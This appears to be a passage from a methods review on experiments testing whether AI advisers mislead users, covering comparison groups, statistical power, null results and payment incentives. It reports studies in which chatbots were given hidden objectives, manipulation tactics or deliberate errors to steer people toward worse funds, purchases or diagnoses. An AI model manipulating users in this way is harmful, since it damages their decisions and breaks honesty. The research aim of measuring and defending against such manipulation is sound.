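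The Standard's *HKU-Tsinghua study finds AI assistants can easily manipulate users* (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper's report on the published study, misstates the size of the effect in two ways. It says participants chose unfavourable options "about five to eight times more often". This greatly exaggerates the result and is impossible on the preprint's rates, since five times the neutral adviser's 28.3% would be over 140% of decisions. The article also reports a rise of up to 38 percentage points as "up to 38 per cent", which understates the result, because a 38% increase on 28.3% would bring the rate to only 39%.

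Researchers use odds ratios because the usual statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes produces them, and that model can account for differences between participants and tasks without predicting a probability above 100%. But a reader cannot tell from an odds ratio alone how many people were affected. An odds ratio of 5 could mean that bad choices rose from 5% to 21%, or from 50% to 83%. Researchers therefore need to report the comparison group's percentage alongside the odds ratio.

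### Slanted cards as the comparison

Akbulut and colleagues compared Gemini 3 Pro with written persuasion in nine studies covering public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India. Participants first gave an opinion on the scale from 0 to 100. Some then discussed the topic with the model for at least five exchanges, while the control group turned over information cards on a screen. The model argued for one side, and the researchers had also selected the cards to make one side look better.

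Everyone then gave a final opinion and was asked both to commit to an action in principle and to commit money. The model changed people's beliefs and behaviour, by different amounts in the three domains. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that developers should test for manipulation in the high-stakes settings where people will use a system.

Slanted cards are a sensible control for measuring what a conversation with the model adds to one-sided information. If the control group had read balanced information, any extra change in the AI group might have come from hearing only one side. Comparing the AI with slanted cards is useful for deciding whether a chatbot gives a propagandist something that a leaflet doesn't. But it doesn't measure how far the AI moves people compared with leaving them alone, because the cards may have moved people too.

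People's starting opinions can distort a comparison between domains when the opinion scale is turned into yes-or-no outcomes. A belief flip occurs when someone crosses the midpoint to the side the adviser favours, for example from 40 to 55. Belief strengthening occurs when someone already on that side moves further along it, for example from 60 to 85. A move from 5 to 45 is much larger than one from 40 to 55, but it counts as neither. The number of flips therefore depends partly on how many people start close to the midpoint and how many already agree with the adviser and so cannot flip.

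If 100 people start on the opposite side and 30 of them switch after talking to an AI, the odds of switching are 30 to 70. The odds ratio also depends on how many people switch in a comparison group of 100 similar people.

| Invented comparison group | People who flip | Odds ratio for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a second opinion without reading anything | 5 of 100 | 8.1 |
| Reads unconvincing slanted cards | 20 of 100 | 1.7 |
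| Reads convincing slanted cards | 30 of 100 | 1.0 |

Suppose a research team wrote unconvincing cards about finance and convincing ones about health, and the AI flipped 30 people in 100 in both domains. Its odds ratio would be 1.7 for finance and 1.0 for health. The difference would come entirely from the quality of the cards, but it would look as if people resist AI on health.

People might really be harder to persuade about health, but an odds ratio measured against slanted cards is weak evidence of this unless the researchers also report how many people changed their minds in each group. Adding a group that reads nothing before giving a second opinion would be even better. It would show how persuasive each set of cards was and let researchers compare the AI's effect across domains against the same baseline.

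### Matching the comparison to the question

Which of these comparisons is right depends on what someone wants to know.

| Question | Suitable comparison group | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Are people worse off using this adviser than deciding alone? | No advice | Neutral chatbot in Greubel and colleagues' experiment: 29 points |
| What happens if someone corrupts an adviser that used to be good? | The same adviser giving good advice | Same chatbot: 53 points |
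| Does an AI mislead people more than a human with the same motive? | A human adviser with that motive | Bank-labelled chatbot: 14 points |
| Does a conversation add anything to one-sided reading? | Slanted written information | Akbulut and colleagues |

Deciding whether people should start using AI advice requires a comparison with people who get no advice, but that comparison alone isn't enough. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* reports five experiments with 3,132 participants, using questions designed so that the AI's advice would be wrong. People with access to AI answered correctly about a third as often as people without it. This result shows how much accuracy people lose when the AI is wrong. To judge whether they would be better off without AI altogether, one would also need to know how often it is wrong in normal use and how much it helps the rest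 of the time.

The second comparison suits a company worried that an attacker will tamper with its assistant, or a customer whose assistant has secretly been given a sales target. *The Illusion of Choice* made this comparison, testing a manipulated system against a neutral version of the same one. The fund experiment's closest equivalent to its fall of up to 50 points for human participants is the 53-point gap between good and bad advice, rather than the fund chatbot's 29 points. Sabour and colleagues' study also fits this comparison, though their neutral adviser may not have been very good. Greubel and colleagues had checked beforehand that their model could identify the better fund.

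To answer the third question, an experiment has to compare the AI with the human advisers it would replace. A bank choosing between a chatbot and its own staff would learn little from a comparison with lay participants, who may not have known which fund was better. The professional advisers are more like the bank's staff, and the chatbot had no clear advantage over them when both promoted the worse fund.

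An experiment with several comparison groups can answer several of these questions at once, but each added group requires either more participants or smaller groups. Sabour and colleagues tested three advisers in each of two domains, which made six groups of about 39 people. With the same number of participants, adding a no-advice group in each domain would have reduced the groups to about 29 people each.

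## How many participants are enough?

Sabour and colleagues' study had about 39 people in each group, which is enough to reveal a very large misleading effect but far too few to reveal a modest one. Researchers can work out how many participants they need with a power calculation. Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if it exists, and the usual target is 80%. An effect counts as detected if the result is statistically significant, meaning that chance would produce a gap at least that large less than 5% of the time if the adviser made no difference.

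Suppose that a share *p*₁ of people choose correctly in one arm and *p*₂ in the other. The number of people needed in each arm is roughly:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% target. The difference between the arms matters most because it is squared, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

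In the fund experiment, the neutral chatbot lowered the share of correct choices from about 64% to 34% when it promoted the worse fund. Detecting a fall of that size takes about 40 people per arm (7.84 × 0.4548 ÷ 0.09). Detecting a fall from 64% to 59% takes about 1,500 per arm (7.84 × 0.4723 ÷ 0.0025).

Greubel and colleagues had about 300 investors for each version of each adviser, far more than they needed to show that the chatbot misled people. But they also wanted to compare advisers, and with 300 people on each side, the study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference is at least about 11 points.

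### Which effect should researchers plan for?

The formula requires the size of the effect, which is what the study is meant to find out. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, advise against using the effect from a small pilot, because researchers tend to follow up pilots with exciting results, and those results are likely to be overestimates. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) ran a pilot of 57 people but replaced its effects with target values, then simulated the full study many times and found that 300 participants would give more than 80% power. The simulations still relied on the pilot for how much people differ from one another, which 57 people can't show very precisely. Liu and Yamamoto (2026), in *How Much Should You Trust Your Power Calculation Results?*, found that estimates of power and required sample size tend to perform poorly in conditions resembling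 typical political science research.

Another option is to plan for the smallest effect that would matter. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) aimed to detect a difference of 0.15 standard deviations, about a quarter of the persuasive effect in its pilot, with 90% power. The researchers admit that they had "no scientific justification for this number". A simple calculation gives about 930 people per arm, but they settled on 500 because they assumed that other information about the participants would explain half of the variation in the outcome, which halves the number needed. This is a good reason to collect an answer before the advice, since people's first answers often predict their final ones.

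Even a very small effect of misleading advice may matter. If an adviser with a million users misleads one extra person in 100, that is 10,000 people. Detecting a fall of that size, from 64% to 63%, would take about 36,000 people per arm.

### Why small studies exaggerate

A small study can miss a real effect, and if it does find one, it will probably overstate the effect's size. The table shows what happens when researchers use arms of different sizes to test an adviser that truly lowers correct choices from 64% to 54%.

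| People per arm | Power | Smallest fall that is significant | Average fall reported, if significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15% | 21 points | 27 points |
| 100 | 30% | 14 points | 18 points |
| 200 | 53% | 10 points | 14 points |
| 376 | 80% | 7 points | 11 points |

With 40 people per arm, a study that measured the true fall of 10 points would not be significant. Only studies that overestimate the fall by chance reach significance, so anyone who reads only significant results will think the adviser is more than twice as harmful as it is. Gelman and Carlin call the factor by which significant results overestimate an effect the exaggeration ratio. It is 1.12 at 80% power and becomes a problem when power falls below about 50%. Below about 10% power, a significant result may well have the wrong sign. Gelman's blog post *Yes, it makes sense to do design analysis* (2017) compares the overestimation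 to the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overpaid.

The experiments by Jones and colleagues may show how a small sample can exaggerate an effect. They tested whether the adviser was more persuasive when arguing for the truth, using people's first conversation with it in cases where it disagreed with them. In the second experiment, it persuaded 88% of people when it was right and 54% when it was wrong, a statistically significant gap of 34 percentage points based on about 50 conversations. The gap was 20 points in the first experiment, only 6 in the relevant part of the third, and 22 across all four. Someone who had read only the second experiment would have thought people were much better at telling good arguments from bad ones.

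### Several decisions by the same person

Researchers often ask each participant for several decisions because this is cheaper than recruiting more people. But if someone is trusting on the first question, they are probably trusting on the second, so another answer from the same person adds less information than an answer from somebody new. The design effect says by how much to discount the total:

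design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the number of decisions per person and *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between decisions by the same person. If *ρ* = 0, each decision adds as much information as one from a new participant, but if *ρ* = 1, a person's decisions after the first add none.

In Sabour and colleagues' study, about 39 people per group made three decisions each, for a total of 117 per group. If *ρ*, the correlation between one person's decisions, were 0.3 (an illustrative value), the design effect would be 1.6, and the 117 decisions would be worth about 73 independent ones. The researchers' power calculation had called for 246 decisions per domain, which they converted to 27 people per group by treating each person's decisions as independent. With a design effect of 1.6, they would have needed about 44 people per group, slightly more than they had.

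This does little to weaken the study's main result. In the preprint, people moved to a bad purchase 33 percentage points more often with the hidden-objective adviser than with the neutral one. If all the decisions were independent, the 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, would run from about 21 to 45 points. With the design effect, it widens to about 18 to 48 points. A weaker result, from the emotional dilemmas, is less secure. There, 28% of decisions moved to the best option with the neutral adviser, compared with 13% with the adviser that also had a list of tactics. The preprint reports this difference as significant, but with *ρ* = 0.3 and a correction for comparing three advisers, it would just miss the threshold.

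Adding more questions per person soon stops helping. At *ρ* = 0.3, ten decisions by one person give as much information as 2.7 independent decisions, and even a thousand would give only as much as 3.3. But the formula assumes that each person has the same adviser throughout. In the quiz experiment by Liu, Salvi and colleagues, the same person could get good advice on one question and bad advice on the next. The researchers could therefore compare each person's answers with good and bad advice, which largely cancelled out differences in how trusting people were.

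### Three scenarios are a sample of three

Recruiting more people also doesn't make up for having too few scenarios. Sabour and colleagues tested only three purchases. Only the number of people matters if the conclusion is about those three decisions, but if it is about purchases in general, the three are a small sample of all the purchases the researchers could have chosen.

Suppose the misleading effect is 45 points for one product, 33 for another and 21 for a third, with so many participants that each figure is exact. The average is 33 points. If we treat the products as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the average effect across purchases in general is about 3 to 63 points. Testing more products would narrow this interval, but adding participants would not, because the three figures are already exact.

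Results can vary a lot between scenarios. Jones and colleagues used 30 questions, and their AI adviser sometimes conceded that the participant was right. One question, about how fast a sourdough starter grows, accounted for 48% of the concessions, while 11 questions produced none. Researchers who happened to use only three questions like the sourdough one would have concluded that AI advisers are bad at defending false answers.

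Media researchers have the same problem. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024) notes that they invest heavily in sampling people and much less in sampling the messages those people see. An experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) does better. Participants chose an e-book from a catalogue of 5,495 with the help of one of five AI models, and a computer randomly picked which titles the chatbot would promote. The result therefore doesn't depend on a few well or badly chosen books, although the experiment tested only books.

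### When a study finds nothing

When the chatbot in the fund experiment promoted the worse fund, investors warned of the bank's interest chose correctly 0.8 percentage points more often than those with the neutral chatbot. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves such an estimate, was 4.0 points. Greubel and colleagues conclude that the chatbot's influence was "undiminished".

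The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about −7 to +8.6 points. The warning may have done nothing, or it may have protected more than 8 people in 100, which would be over a quarter of the chatbot's misleading effect. After adjusting for differences between the participants, the estimate is 3.2 points with a standard error of 3.9, and the upper end of the interval is almost 11 points. The study rules out the possibility that the warning eliminated the misleading effect, but the warning may still have helped a fair amount.

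The e-book experiment had a similar result. When the chatbot promoted certain titles, 61.2% of people chose one of them. With a warning and a "Sponsored" label, 55.5% did. Salvi and colleagues had planned for 400 people per arm to detect a difference of about 10 points, so it isn't surprising that 5.7 points was not significant. The standard errors imply an interval from a reduction of about 12 points to an increase of 1. (The two groups also took part a few weeks apart.)

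*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains what researchers have to do to claim that an effect is negligible. They first decide, before seeing the data, how small an effect would have to be for nobody to care about it. An equivalence test then checks whether the data rule out anything larger in either direction. In practice, the whole 90% confidence interval has to lie within the chosen limits. (It is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests at the 5% level.)

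*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) did this with 1,500 people. Labelling a chatbot as AI changed its persuasive effect by 0.06 points on a 100-point scale, with a 90% interval from −1.97 to 2.08. This interval fell within the limits of ±3.7 points that the researchers had set, so they could conclude that the label made no meaningful difference. Disclosing that the chatbot was trying to persuade people reduced its effect by 6.8 points, which suggests that disclosure can work. This result is consistent with the other two experiments, which had wide intervals, used different warnings, and measured choices instead of opinions.

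The fund experiment's disclosure result would pass an equivalence test only if the limits were about ±7.4 points or wider. With limits of ±5 points, a study would need nearly 1,600 people per arm to have an 80% chance of passing, even if the warning truly had no effect.

Researchers who can't afford enough participants can at least report the smallest effect their study could reliably detect. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), which tested whether chatting with a language model shifts people's values, had 50 people per condition and reported this figure beside every null result. For a simple comparison of two groups of 50, it is about 0.56 standard deviations. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against people's views shifted those views by 0.36 standard deviations. A study with groups of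 50 would miss an effect of that size more often than not.

The persuasion study shows another way to make a null or small result more informative. Covert persuasion had only about a tenth of the effect of the open conversation. A small effect like this might only mean that the instructions to the chatbot were too weak, so the researchers tested equivalent instructions with people who were paid to discuss a particular topic with it.

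### What zero cases can prove

A claim that a model is safe usually rests on a null result, and the most reassuring one is that nothing bad happened. If an event has probability *p*, the chance of never seeing it in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after no cases in *n* trials, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3/*n* (the "rule of three"). If none of 100 people follows a dangerous recommendation, up to 3% of users might still do so. Lowering the limit to one in a thousand takes 3,000 people with no cases.

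In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, the AI adviser didn't concede in any of 702 conversations. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.4% for the true concession rate. But about 140 people took part, each having roughly five conversations, and if advisers concede because a participant is stubborn, conversations with the same person aren't independent. Counting people instead of conversations gives a more cautious limit of about 2%.

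The rule of three rarely applies to the misleading effect, because it requires a count of zero and some people choose badly even without an adviser. To show that a model does not mislead people, a developer has to show that the difference between two groups is small, which takes far more participants than showing that a bad adviser does harm. A small safety study is therefore likely to find no significant harm whether or not the model is safe. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work, found no significant difference in one comparison of how long people took to learn pipetting, but the interval ran from roughly 70% faster with AI to 25% slower.

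### Many outcomes and subgroups

When there is no real effect, a 5% significance threshold gives an average of one false positive in 20 tests. In their first experiment, Jones and colleagues examined eight preregistered hypotheses with 22 statistical tests on data from 123 people. If the adviser had no effect of any kind and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 68%.

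The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05 ÷ 22, or about 0.0023. Thirteen of the 22 tests had p-values below 0.05, including one for an effect opposite to the prediction, and seven had p-values below 0.0023. The correction is too strict here because most of the tests come in pairs that measure the same thing in two ways, but it shows which results are strongest.

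Some of the tests used very few people. In one group, the adviser had been right four times in a row before it argued for a wrong answer, and 23 of 24 people accepted that answer (96%, with a 95% interval of about 80% to 99%). In another, the adviser had been right half the time, and 15 of 21 people accepted the wrong answer (71%, with a 95% interval of about 50% to 86%). Chance alone would have produced about 40%, so even groups this small can show that the adviser misled people. However, only the first result remains statistically significant after the correction, and neither group is large enough to give a precise rate.

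Finding out who is most vulnerable takes many more people, because it means comparing one difference with another. If researchers split their participants into two equal subgroups, the standard error of the difference between the subgroups' effects is twice that of the overall effect. Detecting a difference as large as the overall effect therefore takes four times as many people. Jones and colleagues tested whether the advantage of arguing for the truth depended on the adviser's record. Judging by their standard errors, two of these tests would have had 80% power only if the advantage differed by about 38 points in one test and 44 in the other. Both tests found significant differences, one in the unexpected direction, and the researchers rightly advise caution.

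Null results for subgroups call for the same caution. Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the five AI models they tested and suggest that current models share the ability to persuade customers. But each model had only about 80 customers in the main persuasion arm, so the study could easily have missed a gap of 15 or 20 points between two models.

Correcting for multiple tests reduces false alarms but makes real effects easier to miss. That is sensible when the claim is that something works, but it makes a claim that something doesn't work easier to support. The correction raised the "Sponsored" label's *p*-value (the probability of a difference at least that large if the label did nothing) from about 0.10 to 0.47, which makes the label look like a clear failure.

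### What preregistration and exclusions change

Preregistration makes failed predictions visible. Salvi and colleagues predicted that the label would reduce persuasion, and they had to report that it did not significantly reduce it. But a preregistered analysis can still be flawed. In their fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues planned to compare people's last conversation with their first, to see whether a good record made the adviser more persuasive. They later realised that the adviser had argued for the truth in about 80% of the first conversations but only half of the last ones. The planned test found no significant effect for the AI, but a fairer comparison devised afterwards did. They reported both and labelled the second as exploratory.

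Researchers should also decide in advance whom to exclude, and then check whether they excluded more people from some arms than from others. Jones and colleagues dropped 17 of 140 people, mostly for failing attention checks that everyone took before meeting the adviser, so the adviser can't have caused those failures. In the fund experiment, many of the 498 people excluded had given up while waiting for a partner. Only the arms with a human adviser or a bank representative required a partner, so the investors who remained in those arms may have been more patient than those in the others.

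*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) reports an experiment that reached its target sample size but still had a biased comparison between groups. The researchers needed 85 eligible people in each of four groups, or 340 in total, but had to exclude many more from the group without AI support than from the three groups with it. They assigned the first 400 participants at random, then placed the remaining 151 in whichever groups were still short. This brought them to 340, but the unaided group had been filtered much more heavily than the others. A larger sample would have estimated the difference between the groups more precisely without removing that bias.

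## Do payment and stakes change the result?

Online participants are paid for finishing, and the quickest way to finish is often to accept whatever the adviser suggests. If the adviser misleads them, a critic could argue that the result only reflects how little they cared, and even a very large sample wouldn't answer that objection. Researchers therefore attach money to the decision to give participants a reason to read the details, check what the adviser says and resist a bad recommendation.

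### What participants stand to gain or lose

Participants who receive a flat fee or course credit get the same reward whatever they choose. The choice may also be hypothetical, as it was for Sabour and colleagues' participants, who rated products for a fictional shopper and never had to pay for a bad one. People may still try hard out of interest or conscientiousness, but they lose nothing if they don't.

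A bonus for correct choices gives participants a reason to try. A study is incentive-compatible if participants earn most by choosing what they think is best. Not every bonus achieves this throughout a task. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) describes a study that paid $1 for taking part and another $5 for getting more than 65% of answers right. A participant who is already sure of passing that mark, or of missing it, earns nothing extra by thinking harder about the next question.

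In some experiments, participants' choices have real consequences instead of earning a bonus. In the charity experiment with a £97 lottery prize, a winner who had promised half of it to charity would give up that money.

Akbulut and colleagues used consequences that participants only believed to be real. In the policy studies, British participants could give up some or all of a £3 bonus to support a non-profit organisation, which the researchers had invented. The researchers barred these participants from leaving the browser window so that they couldn't look up the organisation. In the health studies, people could trade part of their bonus for a trial of a food supplement that didn't exist.

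A fictitious stake works as well as a real one as long as people believe it is real. But in these studies the stake applied only to the actions at the end, not to the opinions participants gave before and after the conversation. In the finance studies, participants divided a hypothetical $1,000 (or the local equivalent) between two funds. They learned only after their answer was final that they could stake a small bonus on it, so the bonus can't have made them more careful when dividing the money.

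Kaur and colleagues reviewed 97 studies of AI-assisted decisions with online workers, published up to 2023. Of these, 52 mentioned a bonus, but researchers rarely explained how they had chosen the amount. Only 12 discussed how payment might have affected their results. The few studies that deliberately varied payment had mixed results. In one, rewards affected how much people over-relied on AI, while in another, the amount at stake made no difference to their trust in a model. Kaur and colleagues recommend that researchers decide which behaviour they want to encourage before choosing the amount and the rule for paying it.

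### A few pence for the right fund

The fund experiment was incentive-compatible because investors received the final value of their savings and fund, plus a fixed £2.50. Greubel and colleagues paid £1 for every 400 units of play money.

The index had a 70% chance of rising by 30% in each period and a 30% chance of falling by 10%. On average, it therefore grew by a factor of 0.7 × 1.3 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 1.18. The first of the six payments grew for six periods and the last for only one, so the expected value of the combined growth *G* is:

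1.18 + 1.18² + 1.18³ + 1.18⁴ + 1.18⁵ + 1.18⁶ ≈ 11.14

Multiplying this by the difference between the two funds after fees, and then by 0.25p, gives the expected cost of choosing the worse one.

| Invested per period | Difference between the funds after fees | Expected cost of choosing the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| 15 units (the minimum) | 3.10 units | 8.6p |
| 45 units | 1.30 units | 3.6p |
| 67 units | 0.02 units | less than 0.1p |
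| 100 units | 2.00 units | 5.6p |

Participants earned £4.46 on average and typically took 14 minutes, which is about 32p a minute. The 5.6p gained by picking the better fund therefore equals about ten seconds' pay. Thinking about the choice earns even less than 5.6p on average, because tossing a coin would pick the better fund half the time.

A human adviser received £2.50 if the investor picked the fund they were promoting. That is about 45 times what an investor with 100 units stood to lose, and about 70 times what an investor with 45 units did. Investors therefore had very little financial reason to resist advisers who had good reason to persuade them.

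The imbalance may also have led some investors with a human adviser to follow the advice as a favour. They had been warned about the bonus and may have guessed that the recommended fund would trigger it. Favours can't explain the neutral chatbot's effect, because no participant stood to gain from its advice. The bank-labelled chatbot did have a beneficiary, but it misled no more people than the neutral one, so there is little sign that favours mattered much.

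### The flat-payoff objection

Economists have argued about such small stakes for decades. Harrison (1989), in *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions*, examined experiments in which people's bids differed from what a simple theory predicted. He argued that researchers should look at how much money bidders could expect to lose by bidding differently, rather than at how far their bids were from the prediction. He concluded that, by this measure, the evidence was too weak to reject the theory. Cox, Smith and Walker, whose work he had criticised, objected in a comment on his paper to the premise that money lost is the more natural measure, and noted that he had reconsidered only a small part of the evidence.

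A study can be incentive-compatible, meaning the best choice always pays the most, and still give people almost no reason to look for that choice because others pay nearly as much. This is known as the flat-payoff objection, because a graph of earnings against choices would be nearly flat around the best choice. Hullman and colleagues similarly note that payment should have little effect when a person who uses the information perfectly would earn hardly more than one who ignores it. They recommend simulating both kinds of participant before running a study to show how much careful participants can gain.

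In the fund experiment, 64% of unaided investors chose the better fund with the same few pence at stake, so low stakes alone can't explain why only 34% did when the chatbot promoted the worse one. But low stakes may explain why so many people accepted what the chatbot said, and the effect might be smaller if their own savings were at risk. Investors chose better when the difference between the funds was larger, but a larger difference is also easier to spot, so this doesn't show that the money made them more careful.

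### Telling people what counts as a good answer

Participants also learn from a payment rule how the researchers will judge their decisions. Hullman and colleagues' test requires participants to have this information even when no money is involved. Hullman and colleagues argue that researchers who pay participants should normally use the same rule for paying and scoring. Of the 39 studies they examined in detail, only 7 used the same rule for both, and 14 paid a flat fee.

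The need to use the same rule for payment and scoring is clearest when people can decline to answer. Suppose a right answer earns 10 cents, a wrong one costs 10 cents and "I don't know" pays nothing. Someone who is 40% sure should decline, but if researchers counted only correct answers, that choice would lower the person's score on average.

### Paying people to be right when the AI is wrong

Three of the five experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* used this payment rule, with 2,508 participants in total. The researchers asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, which the AI almost always got wrong. They randomly assigned who could use the AI and who was paid for accuracy. Participants could gain or lose up to 60 cents, which was a lot compared with the base fee of 30p.

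| Experiment | Correct without AI, unpaid → paid | Correct with AI, unpaid → paid | Misleading effect against no AI, unpaid → paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment rule explained once, advice on request | 28% → 33% | 10% → 17% | 18 → 16 points |
| Reminder with every question, advice on request | 28% → 27% | 11% → 16% | 17 → 11 points |
| Reminder with every question, advice shown automatically | 27% → 27% | 7% → 14% | 20 → 13 points |

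Paying participants for accuracy, rather than giving them only the base fee, reduced the misleading effect by about a third in the second and third experiments. In the first, the reduction was small enough to be chance. Participants also asked for advice less often when they were paid for accuracy. In the second experiment, they asked for it on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 without that payment.

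Even so, the published rates from the second experiment imply that paid participants with AI lost about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for those without it. They could have avoided any loss by answering "I don't know" every time, but they gave that answer only 8% of the time, compared with 41% for those without AI. This looks more like misplaced trust than indifference. In the first experiment, the only one of the three that measured confidence, paid participants with AI rated their confidence at 74 out of 100 on average, compared with 38 for those without it.

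The researchers note that they didn't test larger stakes. They also didn't record whether people looked up the answers elsewhere, so payment may have encouraged some to search the web rather than judge the AI's advice more critically.

### When payment helps the comparison group too

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) studied "cognitive surrender", the paper's term for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. Participants took a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles that each have an intuitive but wrong answer. In the third experiment, 450 people could consult a chatbot on all but one of the puzzles. Hidden instructions made the chatbot right on some puzzles and wrong on others.

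About half of the participants received 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and were told immediately whether they had been right. The others got neither the bonus nor the feedback.

| Share of correct answers | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Chatbot right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Chatbot wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Misleading effect against no chatbot | 11.7 points | 18.7 points |
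| Misleading effect against a correct chatbot | 37.8 points | 35.5 points |

With the bonus and feedback, people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong rejected its answer 42% of the time, compared with 20% without them. They were clearly more careful, but the drop in accuracy caused by the misleading chatbot, compared with having no chatbot, didn't shrink. It seems to have grown by 7 percentage points, though that increase could easily be chance because each person solved only one puzzle without the chatbot. As a share of unaided accuracy, the drop was almost the same in both groups, at 28% and 29%.

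The results for people without AI help reconcile the two studies. Someone who doesn't remember the colour of a turtle can't work it out by trying harder, so payment hardly changed unaided accuracy on most of the film questions. Payment could only help people who had the AI, by making them less willing to follow it, and the gap between the groups narrowed. Effort helps people solve puzzles with or without a chatbot, so both groups improved in the puzzle study. Paying for accuracy can therefore make people better at resisting bad advice without reducing the measured misleading effect, and a study that pays everyone the same way can't show whether this has happened.

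Shaw and Nave's experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback either. Someone who learns that the chatbot's last answer was wrong has a reason to doubt the next one, whether or not they are paid. Separating the two effects would take four groups: bonus only, feedback only, both, and neither.

### Would much larger stakes protect people?

The bonuses in these studies were small, and people might be much harder to mislead with a month's income at stake. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested stakes of that size, though without an AI adviser. They gave 1,236 college students in Nairobi tasks known to produce four common errors of judgement, including anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates towards it. Some students received no bonus, some could earn a normal laboratory payment, and others could earn 100 times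 as much, more than a monthly income.

With the very high stakes, students took 40% longer to respond, but their answers improved only slightly or not at all. Enke and colleagues report that none of the errors came close to disappearing. They suggest that extra effort doesn't help with some problems because people don't know how to solve them. According to *Incentives*, an online chapter that discusses the experiment, the main exception was the Cognitive Reflection Test, the kind of task Shaw and Nave used. To do well on it, people mostly have to distrust their first answer.

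Resisting a misleading adviser could be either kind of task. An investor who doesn't know how to combine a fixed fee with a percentage fee may think for longer and still have to rely on the chatbot. But higher stakes might be enough to make an investor check a recommendation they would otherwise have accepted because it sounded plausible. The Nairobi results are therefore a reason to doubt that higher stakes would remove the misleading effect, but they don't show that the effect would stay the same size.

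Raising the exchange rate would be an expensive way to test whether higher stakes change the result of the fund experiment. To make choosing the wrong fund cost £1 for someone investing 100 units, the researchers would have to raise that person's expected earnings from the better fund from about £2.54 to about £46. A separate £1 bonus for choosing the better fund would cost at most £2,300 for all 2,300 investors. However, the bonus would also tell them that one fund was definitely better, and this alone might prompt them to check the adviser's claims. The researchers would therefore need another group who received the same information but had only a few pence at stake.

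## Does it matter who takes part?

Most participants in these experiments are online volunteers, not people who make such decisions for a living. Professionals might be harder to mislead, depending on what kind of expertise they have. They may know the subject, know a good procedure for reaching a decision, or have experience with AI, and they can easily have one without the others.

In the fund experiment, an investor who knew the subject would realise that a fixed purchase fee takes a large share of each small payment, and would have their own answer to compare with the adviser's. One who knew nothing about funds but had good decision habits might work out the total cost on paper before opening the chat. One who knew AI well might ask the chatbot to make the case for the other fund, knowing that it can argue fluently for either.

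Each kind of expertise can also make people easier to mislead. People who know a subject have rules of thumb that an adviser can exploit, as the chatbot could by pointing to Provider B's low management fee. A sound procedure gives the wrong answer if the adviser supplies false figures. Regular users of AI have mostly seen it give useful answers, so they may check less. They may also have learned to look for unintentional errors, which prepares them poorly for an adviser instructed to mislead them.

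### Doctors with training in AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual reference sources. Half received error-free recommendations, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

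Physicians given the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gaps were 14.0 percentage points for diagnostic reasoning and 18.3 for first-choice diagnosis.

These averages cover all six cases, but the advice contained errors in only three. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the unadjusted gap in first-choice diagnoses was about 29 points in the cases with wrong advice. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so even that figure includes physicians who never looked at the advice.

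The comparison group got good advice from the same AI adviser, so the trial doesn't show whether physicians would have done better with no AI. It also can't show whether the course helped, because everyone had taken it. But the course clearly didn't fully protect them from bad advice.

A 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a more specific kind of help. It gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light, derived from three different language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Knowing which answer to doubt may help physicians more than knowing that AI makes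 mistakes, but such warnings work only if the models that produce them catch the error.

### Are experts misled less on the same task?

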